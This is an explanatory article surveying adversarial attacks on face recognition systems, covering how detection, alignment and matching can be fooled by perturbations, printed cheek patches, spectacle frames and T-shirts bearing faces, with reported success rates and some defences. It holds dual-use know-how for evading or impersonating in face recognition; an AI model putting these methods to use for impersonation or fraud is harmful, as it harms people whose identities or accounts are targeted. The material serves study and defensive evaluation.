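# Adversarial attacks on face recognition at inference time, from face detection to gallery matching

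## The stages of a face recognition system and what an attacker can change

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from pictures of their faces. It is used to unlock phones, check in airline passengers and search for police suspects. Research became popular in the early 1990s, but accuracy improved slowly for two decades, until the introduction of deep neural networks. In 2014 a nine-layer network called DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, on which people score 97.53%. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the best systems passed 99.80% within three years.

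A small, carefully computed change to a picture can make these networks give a wrong answer, even when a person sees nothing odd in the picture. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first demonstrating this in 2013. An adversarial attack on face recognition uses such a change to make a system miss a person or mistake them for someone else. In an attack at inference time, after training has finished, the attacker changes only the picture or the scene in front of the camera, not the system's models.

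How much an attacker can achieve this way depends on the whole system, not only the network. The system processes a photograph in several steps before it opens a door or displays a name, and an earlier step may distort or remove a change meant to fool a later one.

### From photograph to decision

Suppose an employee walks up to an office door and a camera takes her picture.

During capture, the camera records light from the person's face, the room and whatever the person is wearing as a grid of colour values. Two pictures of the same person can already differ a great deal at this stage. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells a face recognition service called Rekognition, lists the usual causes: lighting, head pose, camera focus, resolution, objects that cover part of the face, expression, and changes to the skin such as makeup or sunburn. A good system ignores all of these,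 but it should also tell apart two people who look alike. AWS concedes that no setting gives the best of both, since a system that picks up the small differences between identical twins will also react to makeup on the cheekbones. An attacker can exploit this trade-off, because some changes that do not alter who is in the picture will still alter the result.

Detection takes the whole photograph and returns a box around each face, usually with a confidence score that the box contains a face. If the detector returns no box, the later steps have nothing to work on. Microsoft states in its transparency note on the Azure Face service that every other function depends on detection.

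Alignment takes the photograph and the detected face box as input. A landmark detector marks points such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and the system rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points match a fixed set of positions, the landmark template. It then crops and resizes the result. Detection, alignment, cropping and resizing together make up the front end. An attacker who edits the original photograph changes the next network's input only indirectly, because rotation and resizing compute new pixels from the edited ones.

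Next, an embedding network converts the aligned crop into a list of numbers called the embedding. Developers train the network on large sets of labelled faces so that two photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. AWS calls the embedding a "face vector", Microsoft calls it a "facial template", and older papers often use just "template".

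The comparison step computes a single similarity score for two embeddings, commonly from the angle or straight-line distance between them. If the score is above a set threshold, the decision step treats the two embeddings as the same person's.

*Deep Face Recognition* condenses the core of this into one expression. For two face images *x* and *y*, the score is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *M*( *F*(*P*(*x*)), *F*(*P*(*y*)) )

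where *P* prepares a face, *F* extracts its features and *M* compares the two results. The survey assumes that detection and alignment have already happened. To describe a deployed system, *P* has to include them too, and then *P* may return nothing at all.

The last two steps are needed because the people a system has to recognise are usually absent from its training data. A network could be trained to output "Alice Smith" in the way an image classifier outputs "cat" or "dog", but an office cannot retrain a network whenever it hires someone. It can instead compute one more embedding and store it. The attacker's target is therefore normally a stored vector and a threshold rather than a label on a fixed list.

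NIST's *FRVT Ongoing 1:1*, the interface the US standards institute uses to evaluate vendors' algorithms, also separates computing embeddings from comparing them, with one operation to generate a template and another to match templates. Many systems also run a liveness check, or presentation attack detection, to establish that a live face is in front of the camera and not a print, screen or mask.

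### Enrolment and query, verification and identification

A face recognition system can admit someone at a door only if it already holds an embedding of their face, stored at enrolment. AWS's *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* describes a system in which the employer scans employees' badge photographs, and Rekognition extracts the faces and stores them as vectors. When an employee arrives, the system searches those vectors using a picture from the door camera, called the probe. The stored embeddings are the gallery, which AWS calls a collection, and it contains no photographs.

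Enrolment and query use much the same steps, but they happen months or years apart and often under different supervision. For example, a clerk may watch the badge photograph being taken, while the camera at the door may be unattended. An inference-time attacker controls the probe but cannot change the gallery, which may contain several pictures of each person. Microsoft's *Verify and identify faces* recommends adding several images of each individual, preferably in various poses, and AWS lets customers combine several vectors of one person into a single user vector to improve accuracy.

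A query is either verification or identification. Verification compares the probe with one claimed identity. Microsoft's example is a banking app that compares a selfie with the photograph on the customer's identity document. Identification searches the whole gallery for the person in the probe, as when an image from a camera at a secured door is compared with those of everyone permitted to enter. Microsoft suggests that customers can run identification first, then use verification as a final check on the result.

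An employee at AWS's door is proving who she is, as in verification, but she never claims a name, so the system searches the entire collection. An impostor can therefore get in by resembling anyone on the staff, while an impostor at the bank would have to resemble one particular customer.

Even without an attacker, the system can make two errors in both kinds of query. It can accept two different people as the same person (a false match) or reject two pictures of the same person (a false non-match). The false match rate, which many papers call FAR, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

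### How much a commercial service reveals

The AWS service card for Rekognition, current as of October 2024, describes four steps: locate the face, extract the head region and bring it upright, convert the crop into a face vector, and compare vectors. These correspond closely to detection, alignment, embedding and comparison. The list omits the decision stage because that is left to the customer. Rekognition returns a similarity score between 0 and 100, and each customer decides what counts as a match through a threshold, human judgement or both, so two customers can reach opposite answers about the same photograph.

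A customer sees only some of these steps, and AWS never returns the face vectors. According to AWS's reference page *SearchFacesByImage*, Rekognition detects the largest face in the image and searches the collection with that face alone. The response gives the box around the face, the confidence that the box contains a face, and a list of matches with the most similar first. To search for a smaller face, the customer has to crop it out and submit it separately, or use a different operation. So if a larger face is in the frame, such as one on a poster behind the employee, Rekognition searches for the face on the poster instead. The returned box would show this to anyone who looked at it.

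The service also has a quality filter, which can discard faces that are too blurry or in too extreme a pose, and objects that the detector mistook for faces. Searches are unfiltered by default. For enrolment, according to AWS's *IndexFaces*, Rekognition sets a quality bar by default, and the response lists the faces it did not store because of problems such as blur, darkness, small size or lack of detail. A customer who keeps the defaults therefore screens the gallery but not the probe, which is the picture an outsider is most likely to control.

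Turning the filter on would give limited protection, because every reason on AWS's list for rejecting an image concerns ordinary bad photography. A sharp, frontal, well-lit picture with a slight adversarial change has none of these defects. Microsoft's equivalent has the same limitation. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* describes it as flagging problems with lighting, blur, occlusion and head angle. Microsoft recommends using only "high" quality images for enrolment and at least "medium" for identification.

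Rekognition's operations respond differently when they find no face. *SearchFacesByImage* returns InvalidParameterException, the same error it returns for any input that breaks a constraint, so a customer who logs only error names cannot tell a missed face from a malformed request. A related operation, which searches for users instead of individual faces, gives a more helpful response. According to AWS's *search-users-by-image*, it returns an empty list of matches and omits the record of the searched face. When it does search a face, the response shows about as much of the front end's work as a Rekognition customer can see. The record includes landmark positions, head pose, brightness, and sharpness, and a separate list gives any faces the operation detected but did not search, with reasons.

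Microsoft's service is structured similarly. Its confidence score runs from 0 to 1, and Microsoft warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match. Identification returns a list of candidate faces that score above the threshold. Microsoft limits the service to managed customers and approved partners, which restricts who can experiment on it directly.

### Perturbations and the attacker's aims

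A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to the image. If *x* is the original and δ the perturbation, the system receives *x* + δ. The perturbation budget limits how large δ may be. Often it is the largest change allowed to any colour value. With values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, each value may change by at most 8. A patch instead confines the perturbation to one region, such as a sticker or a spectacle frame, where the change may be any size.

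Vakhshiteh and colleagues set the problem up the other way round. They require the output to be wrong and then look for the smallest perturbation that makes it so, with size measured over the whole image:

minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂ subject to *F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*)

with *x*′ a valid image and *F* here standing for the label that a classifier gives. For a system that compares embeddings, it is clearer to write the aims in terms of the threshold. Let *s*(*x*, *g*) be the score of picture *x* against a stored embedding *g*, let τ be the threshold and let ε be the budget. Then the attacker wants one of two things:

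- Dodging: *s*(*x* + δ, *g*) < τ, where *g* is the attacker's own record.
- Impersonation: *s*(*x* + δ, *g*) ≥ τ, where *g* is another person's record.

In both cases, no pixel of δ may exceed ε. If the gallery holds several embeddings of the attacker, a dodging attack must bring the similarity to every one of them below the threshold.

The literature does not define dodging consistently. Vakhshiteh and colleagues define it as an attack that makes the system mistake a face for some other, arbitrary face. That definition suits a classifier that always returns an identity. A system with a threshold can also return no match, which is enough for someone avoiding a watch list. Dodging here therefore means only that the system fails to match a person to their own record. This is generally easier than impersonating a specific person because, as Vakhshiteh and colleagues point out, an attack with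 no particular target has more possible outputs to choose from.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their goal. A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters. An outsider attacking Rekognition is in this position, since AWS returns neither the embeddings nor the model that produces them. Such an attacker can still build a perturbation using a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Vakhshiteh and colleagues report that transfer is easier between networks that share an architecture but differ in training data than between networks that differ in both. They also distinguish perturbations made for one image from universal ones, which work on many images without being recomputed, and note that most published attacks are image-specific.

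Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended decision at a stated threshold. The threshold matters because a perturbation that lowers a score from 95 to 85 changes the decision if the customer's threshold is 90, but not if it is 80.

### Inference-time attacks and poisoning

Attacks at inference time are also called evasion attacks. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data used to build the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion and data poisoning as separate keywords.

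Distinguishing poisoning from inference-time attacks takes some care in face recognition, because an attacker can corrupt either the embedding network or the gallery in advance. In *SoK*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues survey tools that people can use against unwanted face recognition and sort them by five stages: image collection, image processing, training of the feature extractor, creation of the reference database (the gallery), and query matching. Image processing includes detection and alignment, and query matching runs from the probe's embedding to the decision. Poisoning targets training or the reference database, while an inference-time attack alters the query image and so affects its processing or matching.

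Fawkes, a tool from 2020, perturbs the reference pictures, whereas an inference-time attack perturbs the probe and leaves the reference pictures clean. A user runs Fawkes on her own photographs before she posts them online. It makes changes too slight to notice, which move the photographs' embeddings away from where her face belongs. If a company later scrapes the photographs and trains a small classifier on their embeddings, the classifier associates her name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a camera then takes an ordinary, unperturbed picture of her, the classifier returns the wrong match.

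Fawkes does little for somebody whose unaltered pictures are already in the database, because, as Wenger and colleagues observe, a modern system needs only one unaltered picture to identify a person. An altered probe works even when the gallery records are accurate, but it protects its user only for that one query.

Some attacks do not fit this classification neatly. LowKey, a tool from 2021, alters reference photographs much as Fawkes does, but it is designed for systems that look up the nearest stored embeddings without training on the altered photographs. Strictly, then, it poisons the gallery rather than any training data. Some operators also add probe photographs to the gallery after matching, as US border authorities do with photographs of arriving foreign travellers, so a perturbed probe could become a poisoned reference. Wenger and colleagues found no tool designed to exploit this.

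Most of the research in the survey, which runs to 2021, concerns the processing and matching of images. A count of its table, excluding methods that only prevent image collection, gives ten tools aimed at processing, fifteen at query matching, two at training and three at the reference database. Of these thirty, seven require white-box access, which the survey describes as often unrealistic, and only twelve had been tested against a real-world system. These figures may not apply to phones and banking apps, since the survey excludes verification.

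### Attack or protection

Wenger and colleagues treat the person who avoids recognition as the attacker and the system's operator as the party under attack, though many of their readers would reverse these roles. Calling it an attack seems natural when an impostor alters a picture to get into someone else's account, but most people would call it privacy protection when a protester alters a picture so that a company that scraped her photographs cannot name her. Both can use the same technique and even the same code. In this literature, "attack" is a technical term, used without moral judgment of the person who carries one out.

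The protective use can still cause harm. Wenger and colleagues raise the possibility that such a tool makes the system mistake its user for someone else in the database. If the user was doing something illegal, the police may arrest that other person. It therefore matters to that person whether a dodge ends in no match or a wrong match.

### What each failure looks like from outside

A customer of a commercial service has to infer what went wrong from the output, which is often ambiguous. A face with no matches may belong to somebody who dodged successfully or to a stranger who never enrolled. A successful impersonation looks like any other match. Front-end failures are easier to spot if somebody reads the fields in which they appear. The specific fields in the table are Rekognition's, and the link from each error to its sign is an inference from how the stages work.

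| Stage | Error a perturbation could cause | Sign in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | An object, makeup or projected light hides or distorts the face in the picture | Low brightness or sharpness; an occlusion flag, where the operation returns one; often no sign |
| Detection | The detector misses the face | An error from the face search; an empty match list and no searched face from the user search |
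| Detection | The detector boxes an object, or the search uses another person's face | A box in the wrong place, perhaps with low confidence |
| Alignment | Misplaced landmarks produce a tilted, shifted or badly scaled crop | Landmark positions or head pose that disagree with the photograph, where the operation returns them |
| Embedding | The vector moves away from the person's own record or towards someone else's | None directly, since the service withholds vectors; only the scores change |
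| Comparison | The score against the right record falls, or the score against a wrong record rises | Lower similarity or a different order of matches, visible only beside a clean picture of the same person |
| Decision | The score crosses the threshold in the attacker's favour | Dodging: no match, or a list without the right person. Impersonation: an ordinary-looking match with the wrong person |

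## Face detection and how it can be made to fail

A face can be anywhere in a photograph and of any size, so a detector gives a face score to a very large number of candidate boxes at several scales and discards those that score below a cut-off. A single face usually leaves a cluster of boxes a few pixels apart. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box in the cluster and removes the others that overlap it.

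The first practical face detector, by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, looked for hand-designed patterns of light and dark. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) describes it as fast but poor in dim light and on faces not seen from the front. CV Dazzle, a project that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010, used make-up and hairstyles to break up the patterns the detector looked for. Both are now mostly obsolete because current detectors use neural networks that learn their own patterns.

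### MTCNN and RetinaFace

MTCNN, a detector still common in research, comes from *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (2016). It makes a series of smaller copies of the photograph, called an image pyramid, then applies three networks in turn.

The Proposal Network, or P-Net, examines windows of 12 by 12 pixels in every copy. A face 120 pixels wide fits such a window only in a copy about a tenth as wide as the original, so the detector needs the pyramid. P-Net is small and lets through many windows that contain no face. The Refine Network, R-Net, rejects many of these and corrects the position of the rest. The Output Network, O-Net, refines the boxes again and marks five landmarks on each face, which the system later uses for alignment. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.6 for P-Net and 0.7 for the other two, and describe these values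 as widely used.

RetinaFace detects faces in a single pass. Detectors of this type generally lay a fixed grid of boxes, called anchors, over the image and predict a face score and a position correction for each. The grid can be very dense; one detector discussed below has anchors of four sizes at every fourth pixel, which makes 240,000 boxes in a 1,200 by 800 pixel photograph. Deng, Guo and Zhou (2019), in *RetinaFace*, labelled five landmarks by hand on the pictures of WIDER FACE, a large detection benchmark, and found that training on these labels made the detector markedly better at difficult faces. The detector reached an average precision of 91.4% on the benchmark's hard set.

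### Three aims

An attacker can try to push the score of every box on the real face below the cut-off, so that the system misses the person. They can also create a false face by raising the score of a box that contains no face, or change which face the system selects when the picture contains several.

The first aim is the most studied, and it is easy to write down. Let *p*ᵢ(*x*) be the score of candidate box *b*ᵢ in picture *x*, let *B* be the box around the true face, and let *c* be the cut-off. The attacker wants *p*ᵢ(*x* + δ) < *c* for every box that substantially overlaps *B*. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, use a loss that amounts to this:

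minimise over δ: (1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ(*x* + δ), summed over the *N* boxes with IoU(*b*ᵢ, *B*) > 0.6

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

The sum has to include all these boxes because if the attack eliminates only the best one, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best, which is in almost the same place. The average is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, since it can fall a long way while one box stays above the cut-off, and one box is enough for the system to find the face.

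### Hiding a face

MTCNN runs three networks in series, and a face has to pass all three to be detected. The networks are hard to optimise against together, but an attacker needs to defeat only one. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues chose P-Net, although they suggest that its small window makes it resistant to small artefacts on a face.

In their white-box attack, they optimised greyscale patterns over photographs with different head positions and brightness, so that the patterns would still work when filmed, and printed them on an ordinary printer. A tester wore them on his cheeks or on a surgical mask. To save computation, they attacked only the three pyramid scales that contributed most to detection. In videos taken close up, at mid-range and from far away, MTCNN missed the face significantly more often with the patterns than without them. Each pattern was made for a particular wearer and detector,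 and the patterns did not transfer well to people who were absent from the training photographs.

Yang and colleagues wanted one patch that works on any face. They digitally pasted it onto the upper part of each face in WIDER FACE, at half the width and height of a square face box. They tested it on a single-pass detector with a cut-off of 0.99. The results below are for WIDER FACE's easy set.

| Patch | Share of true faces found | Share of reported boxes that held a true face |
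|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photograph of another face (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Optimised to hide the true face | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to hide the true face and avoid false ones | 20.6% | 98.2% |

The optimised patch clearly works, but some of the drop comes from covering part of the face, since plain noise alone causes a drop of 18.5 percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' figures, pasting on a photograph of a face roughly halves the share of true faces found, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it causes no significant drop.

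In the fourth row, almost everything the detector still reported was false, because the patch had come to look like a face and the detector put a box around it. This happened whether the optimisation started from noise, a lemon or a parachute. An attack with the first aim had achieved the second by accident, which doesn't help someone who wants the system to report nothing. Yang and colleagues fixed this by also suppressing high-scoring boxes that overlap the patch, but the detector then found about a fifth of the faces instead of almost none, as the last row shows. Shrinking the patch also made it much less effective. With this version at 60% of its original scale, the detector found 62.5% of the faces, compared with 73.4% with no patch.

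They also tested transfer, using patches built on other detectors. Patches built on SSD and RetinaNet left the target detector finding just under 30% of the easy faces. A patch built on Faster R-CNN left it finding only 3.8%, but their Faster R-CNN used the target detector to propose its boxes, so the figures near 30% are the better guide to how well a patch transfers to an unfamiliar detector.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, trained a patch on three public detectors at once (MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes) so that it would transfer to others. For each detector, they computed a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to its face score, and then averaged the three maps. They adjusted the patch until the averaged map was as even as possible rather than concentrated on the face. The reasoning is that different detectors rely on much the same parts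 of a face, so a pattern that disrupts the shared map should also work on a detector the attacker has never seen.

The patches were two printed squares of 5 by 6 cm, one on each cheek. Against detectors outside the training set, the best success rate was 97.5%, at a distance of 60 cm. Training against two detectors instead of one improved the success rate at that distance by 40%, and adding a third improved it by another 12%. Patches with random textures did not prevent detection, so covering the cheeks was not enough. The camera apps of four phones and a laptop failed to find the wearer's face. A surveillance camera with a temperature sensor also failed to find it and stopped measuring temperature.

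The experiments by Ma and colleagues are the strongest evidence that a printed pattern can hide a face from a detector the pattern's maker knows nothing about, but this evidence comes from people less than a metre from the camera with large black-and-white squares on their faces. The effect dropped rapidly as the patches got narrower. For several detectors it also weakened with distance, possibly because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. A human guard would notice the squares, although the team also made a version disguised as part of a medical mask.

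Hiding a face from a detector is much harder when the patch doesn't cover any of the face. Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, digitally cut people out of their pictures and placed them in front of a background tiled with copies of a patch. They tried to promote boxes that only partly overlap the face, rather than suppress the boxes on it, so that the detector would report a misplaced box. They counted a face as missed if no reported box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with it.

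With the patch, a detector called S3FD still found 1,967 of 3,000 faces in a dataset with many small faces. The patch had little effect in press-conference videos with large faces, where S3FD found 3,227 of 3,315. MTCNN found only 513 of the 3,000 faces in the first dataset, but the list of true faces came from S3FD, and Okano and colleagues give no figure for MTCNN without the patch, so it may have missed many of them anyway.

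An older patch by Lee and Kolter, tested for comparison, is a good example of the second aim. With this patch, S3FD found 2,967 of the 3,000 real faces but also reported 38,235 false ones, about 13 per picture. A system that processes every box would then compute embeddings for many background regions, while one that keeps only a single box might keep the wrong one.

### Why a missed face matters more in a search than at a gate

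Suppose the police use face recognition to look for a suspect among the people in a station. If the detector misses his face, the system never compares it with the gallery, however good the embedding network is. Nobody is likely to notice the miss, because the operator does not know how many faces to expect.

At a gate, a missed face normally keeps the door shut, because the system has nothing to match. When Ma and colleagues tried their patches on Alipay's face-payment function, the app reported that it had detected no face. That failure does not let the user pay with somebody else's account. An undetected person would get through a gate only if the operator had set it to open on an error, or if a guard let through people whose faces the camera could not detect.

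Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) write in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* that security systems commonly raise a "no face alarm" when a picture contains no detectable face, but that surveillance systems mostly do not, because the people they film don't have to present their faces properly.

Even in a search, the attacker has to keep evading detection. Ma and colleagues filmed a tester wearing a patch as he moved his head at three distances. The detector found his face in 3 of 575 frames at 30 cm, 11 of 645 at 60 cm and 19 of 352 at 90 cm. Without the patch, it found his face in all 647 frames. The miss rate of about 95% at 90 cm is high for a single picture, but a camera that films somebody for ten seconds may take 250 frames. At that rate, the detector would find his face in a dozen or so of them, and one sharp frame may be enough to identify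 him.

### An impersonator must still be detected

A person avoiding a search succeeds if either detection or matching fails, but an impersonator needs both to succeed. These two requirements can conflict. A larger patch gives the impersonator more pixels with which to move the embedding towards the victim's, but it also hides more of the features that the detector relies on.

Singh and colleagues, who work at NEC, measured this conflict with MTCNN and an embedding network. They added spectacle frames digitally to pictures of five people and had white-box access to the whole system. On the clean pictures, P-Net's mean face score ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across the five. Large frames with random content lowered it to between 0.47 and 0.55, and the detector lost the face. They then optimised the content of the frames for both purposes together:

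minimise over δ: α · *L*_det(δ) + *L*_match(δ)

Here *L*_det penalises a fall in P-Net's face score, *L*_match is the distance between the embeddings of the altered picture and the victim's picture, and α sets the weight of *L*_det. With the optimised frames, the score rose back to between 0.85 and 0.95, mostly higher than for the bare face. The embedding network accepted the impersonation every time. The attack on the whole system succeeded every time for four of the five people and 67% of the time for the fifth.

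In experiments, attacks optimised against only the face detector or only the embedding network fooled that component every time, but fewer than half also fooled the other. An attack success rate for the embedding network alone can therefore badly overstate how often the attack would fool the complete system.

The same method can also help someone avoid recognition without setting off a no-face alarm. Singh and colleagues kept the face detectable and moved its embedding away from the person's own record, which worked for all five people. For surveillance, they reversed the detection term and used thin frames, so that fooling either component would be enough. They tested only five people with digital frames, which is a small basis for any success rate. The experiment does show that both aims can be met together, at least by an attacker who knows both networks.

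### When the system selects the wrong face

The third aim can be achieved with a picture of a face, without an optimised pattern. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) printed computer-generated faces on 100 ordinary T-shirts. Eight people wore them in eight poses, which gave 1,608 pictures. In their scenario, an impostor with a stolen passport approaches an automated border gate, wearing a T-shirt printed with the passport owner's face under a jacket, and opens the jacket in front of the camera.

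Three detectors (MTCNN, RetinaFace and one from the dlib toolkit) found the face on the shirt in more than 99% of pictures on average, whatever the pose. The difficulty was hiding the wearer's own face. When it was uncovered and looking straight ahead, all three detectors found both faces every time. A surgical mask reduced detection of the real face only to 97% on average. When the wearer covered it with their hands, detection fell much further, to 12% of pictures for RetinaFace, 10% for MTCNN and 0.5% for dlib.

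When a system detects both faces, its selection rule determines what happens next. A system that takes the highest-scoring face would choose almost at random, since MTCNN and RetinaFace gave the two nearly identical scores. Rekognition's face search takes the largest face, so it should select a print bigger than the wearer's head, though this study did not test that. Ibsen and colleagues point out that a system might also stop, take another picture or call a human.

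They then compared the shirts' faces with pictures of the same artificial people, using the open-source network ArcFace and one commercial system. At a false match rate of 0.1%, between 92.7% and 99.6% of the shirts matched. The higher figures came from shirts printed with the exact picture on file, which someone with a stolen passport could copy. But the researchers cropped the shirts' faces before this test, so the match rates assume that the system has already selected the face on the shirt, and they don't measure how often the full attack would succeed at a gate.

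*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple check for faces printed on T-shirts. It runs a person detector alongside the face detector and measures the gap between the top of the lowest face box and the top of the highest body box. The gap is small for a real face, which is near the top of the body, and larger for a face printed on the chest. A large gap therefore signals an attack, whether or not the wearer has hidden their own face.

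The check perfectly separated the 1,608 attack pictures from the 152 pictures of people presenting themselves normally. The best of five earlier methods had an error rate of about 12.5% at the setting where it missed attacks as often as it rejected genuine users. All five examined only the cropped face, which does not contain the evidence because it leaves out the body.

Perfect separation on one dataset deserves some caution, particularly as the researchers chose the best threshold using the same pictures. Everyone in them stood alone in front of a white wall. The check assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable at a border gate that admits people one at a time. In a crowd, it would flag a child standing in front of a parent as an attack. The check would also miss someone who held the shirt up in front of their own face, so Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining it with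 checks on the cropped face.

### Telling a missed face from a failed match

A missed face, a wrongly selected face and a failed match can all be reported as "no match", so the tester has to record the detector's boxes and scores for every picture as well as the final decision. The tester first runs a clean picture and notes where the face is, then runs the altered one. If no box above the cut-off overlaps the face, the detector missed it. If the only box passed on is around a poster or a shirt, the system selected the wrong face. If the box is in the right place but the similarity is below the matching threshold, the match failed.

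To test whether a perturbation that hid the face would also have defeated the embedding network, the tester crops the altered picture by hand, using the face's bounding box from the clean picture, and sends the crop to that network. If the crop still matches the person's record, the attack defeated only the detector, and a different detector might undo it. The tester also needs a control patch of the same size with random content, since Yang and colleagues' noise patch hid many faces by itself.

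Average precision, the usual metric for detectors, is a poor measure of these attacks. It depends on whether true faces rank above false ones, so an attack that lowers all confidence scores together can push every face below the detection threshold without changing average precision. In Okano and colleagues' test on small faces, S3FD lost a third of the faces while its average precision stayed at 0.999.

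## Alignment and cropping, and what they do to a perturbation

Alignment and resizing compute new pixels from those in the photograph, so a perturbation tuned to one version of the picture can lose most of its effect in another.

### Fitting a face to the template

The landmark template gives each of the five landmarks from MTCNN or RetinaFace a fixed position in a 112 by 112 pixel crop. In the template used with ArcFace, the eyes are 35.24 pixels apart.

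Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the detected landmarks and *q*₁ to *q*₅ their template positions. A similarity transform moves a point *p* to *sRp* + *t*, where *s* is a scale, *R* a rotation and *t* a shift. The system chooses the transform that brings the landmarks closest to the template:

minimise over *s*, *R*, *t*: Σ ‖*sRp*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ‖²

Shinji Umeyama published a direct solution to this least-squares problem in 1991, and in two dimensions it is short. Let *p̄* and *q̄* be the averages of the two sets of points. Write (*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) for *p*ᵢ − *p̄* and (*u*′ᵢ, *v*′ᵢ) for *q*ᵢ − *q̄*, and let *D* = Σ(*u*ᵢ² + *v*ᵢ²). Then

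*a* = Σ(*u*ᵢ*u*′ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*v*′ᵢ) / *D*

*b* = Σ(*u*ᵢ*v*′ᵢ − *v*ᵢ*u*′ᵢ) / *D*

The scale is √(*a*² + *b*²), the rotation is the angle whose cosine and sine are in the ratio *a* to *b*, and the shift is *t* = *q̄* − *sRp̄*.

The transform has only four adjustable numbers (*a*, *b* and the two parts of the shift), while five landmarks have ten coordinates, so the fit is almost never exact. The transform cannot widen a face or move the eyes apart without enlarging everything else, so it preserves the proportions that help to identify the face. The formula for *t* places the average of the detected landmarks on the average of the template, which reduces the effect of an error in any one landmark. If a perturbation moves one detected landmark by 5 pixels, the average of the five moves by only 1.

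The system then warps the photograph, using the inverse transform to find the point in it that matches each of the 112 by 112 positions in the crop. That point usually falls between pixels, so the system interpolates, commonly by taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels (bilinear interpolation). Anything in the photograph that falls outside the crop is lost.

Call this whole operation *A*. As long as the landmarks stay fixed, every pixel in the crop is a weighted sum of pixels in the photograph, and therefore

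*A*(*x* + δ) = *A*(*x*) + *A*(δ)

The embedding network receives the resampled perturbation *A*(δ) instead of the δ that the attacker added. In practice, the system finds the landmarks in the perturbed image, so δ may also change *A* by moving the crop.

### Two ways to shrink a photograph

Researchers often skip alignment when they test attacks. The preprint *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods for protecting photographs from face recognition, mostly by reading their released code. It found that only one, TIP-IM (2021), detects and aligns the face in its own evaluation. Most of the others shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size or crop it to the detector's box.

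Suppose the photograph is 256 pixels wide. Shrinking all of it to 112 pixels takes one sample every 2.29 pixels. An aligned crop covers a region about 199 pixels wide and takes one sample every 1.78 pixels. The crop samples the face about 1.28 times as densely in each direction, so the eyes are 35 pixels apart in the crop but about 27 in the shrunken photograph.

This matters most for a perturbation that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. If the attacker raises one pixel by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16, a sample exactly on the raised pixel picks up the full change, while a sample halfway between the two picks up none. An attack optimised through the whole-photograph resize can fit its values to the points which that resize samples. Alignment samples the photograph at other points, where the changes partly cancel. A smooth perturbation is less fragile because nearby points have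 nearly the same value.

### What a realistic front end costs an attack

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 portraits from the FFHQ dataset. They used MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack that repeatedly nudges each pixel up or down according to the gradient, and limited the total change to 16 out of 255 per pixel. They optimised each perturbation on three of four embedding networks (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), tested it on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test network.

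The researchers tested dodging attacks and counted one as successful if the altered photograph's similarity to its clean version fell below a threshold set for a false match rate of 1%, or if the detector missed the face. They set this threshold separately for each front end because they criticized the fixed thresholds that other studies reuse.

The attack succeeded 54.8% of the time when the whole photograph was shrunk, but 24.4% of the time when the same files went through MTCNN face detection, alignment and cropping. The change in preprocessing alone cut the measured success rate by more than half.

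A second attack, which the same team had developed earlier, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. It predicts how far each pixel may change and concentrates the perturbation on the face.

To find the cause, the team took 300 photographs and added the parts of the front end one at a time. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, after each addition.

| Added to the front end | MI-FGSM | Attack concentrated on the face |
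|---|---|---|
| Cropping: remove the perturbation outside the crop | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling: use the aligned crop's scale and sampling positions | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmark shift: find the landmarks in the altered picture | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Nearly all of MI-FGSM's loss of effectiveness came from resampling the part of the perturbation that remained after cropping. The crop discards 39% of the photograph and a similar share of the perturbation, but the discarded part contributed little to the attack.

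The perturbation moved MTCNN's landmarks by 2.56 pixels, so the system cropped the face a little off position. This helped the attacker slightly by making the face harder to recognise.

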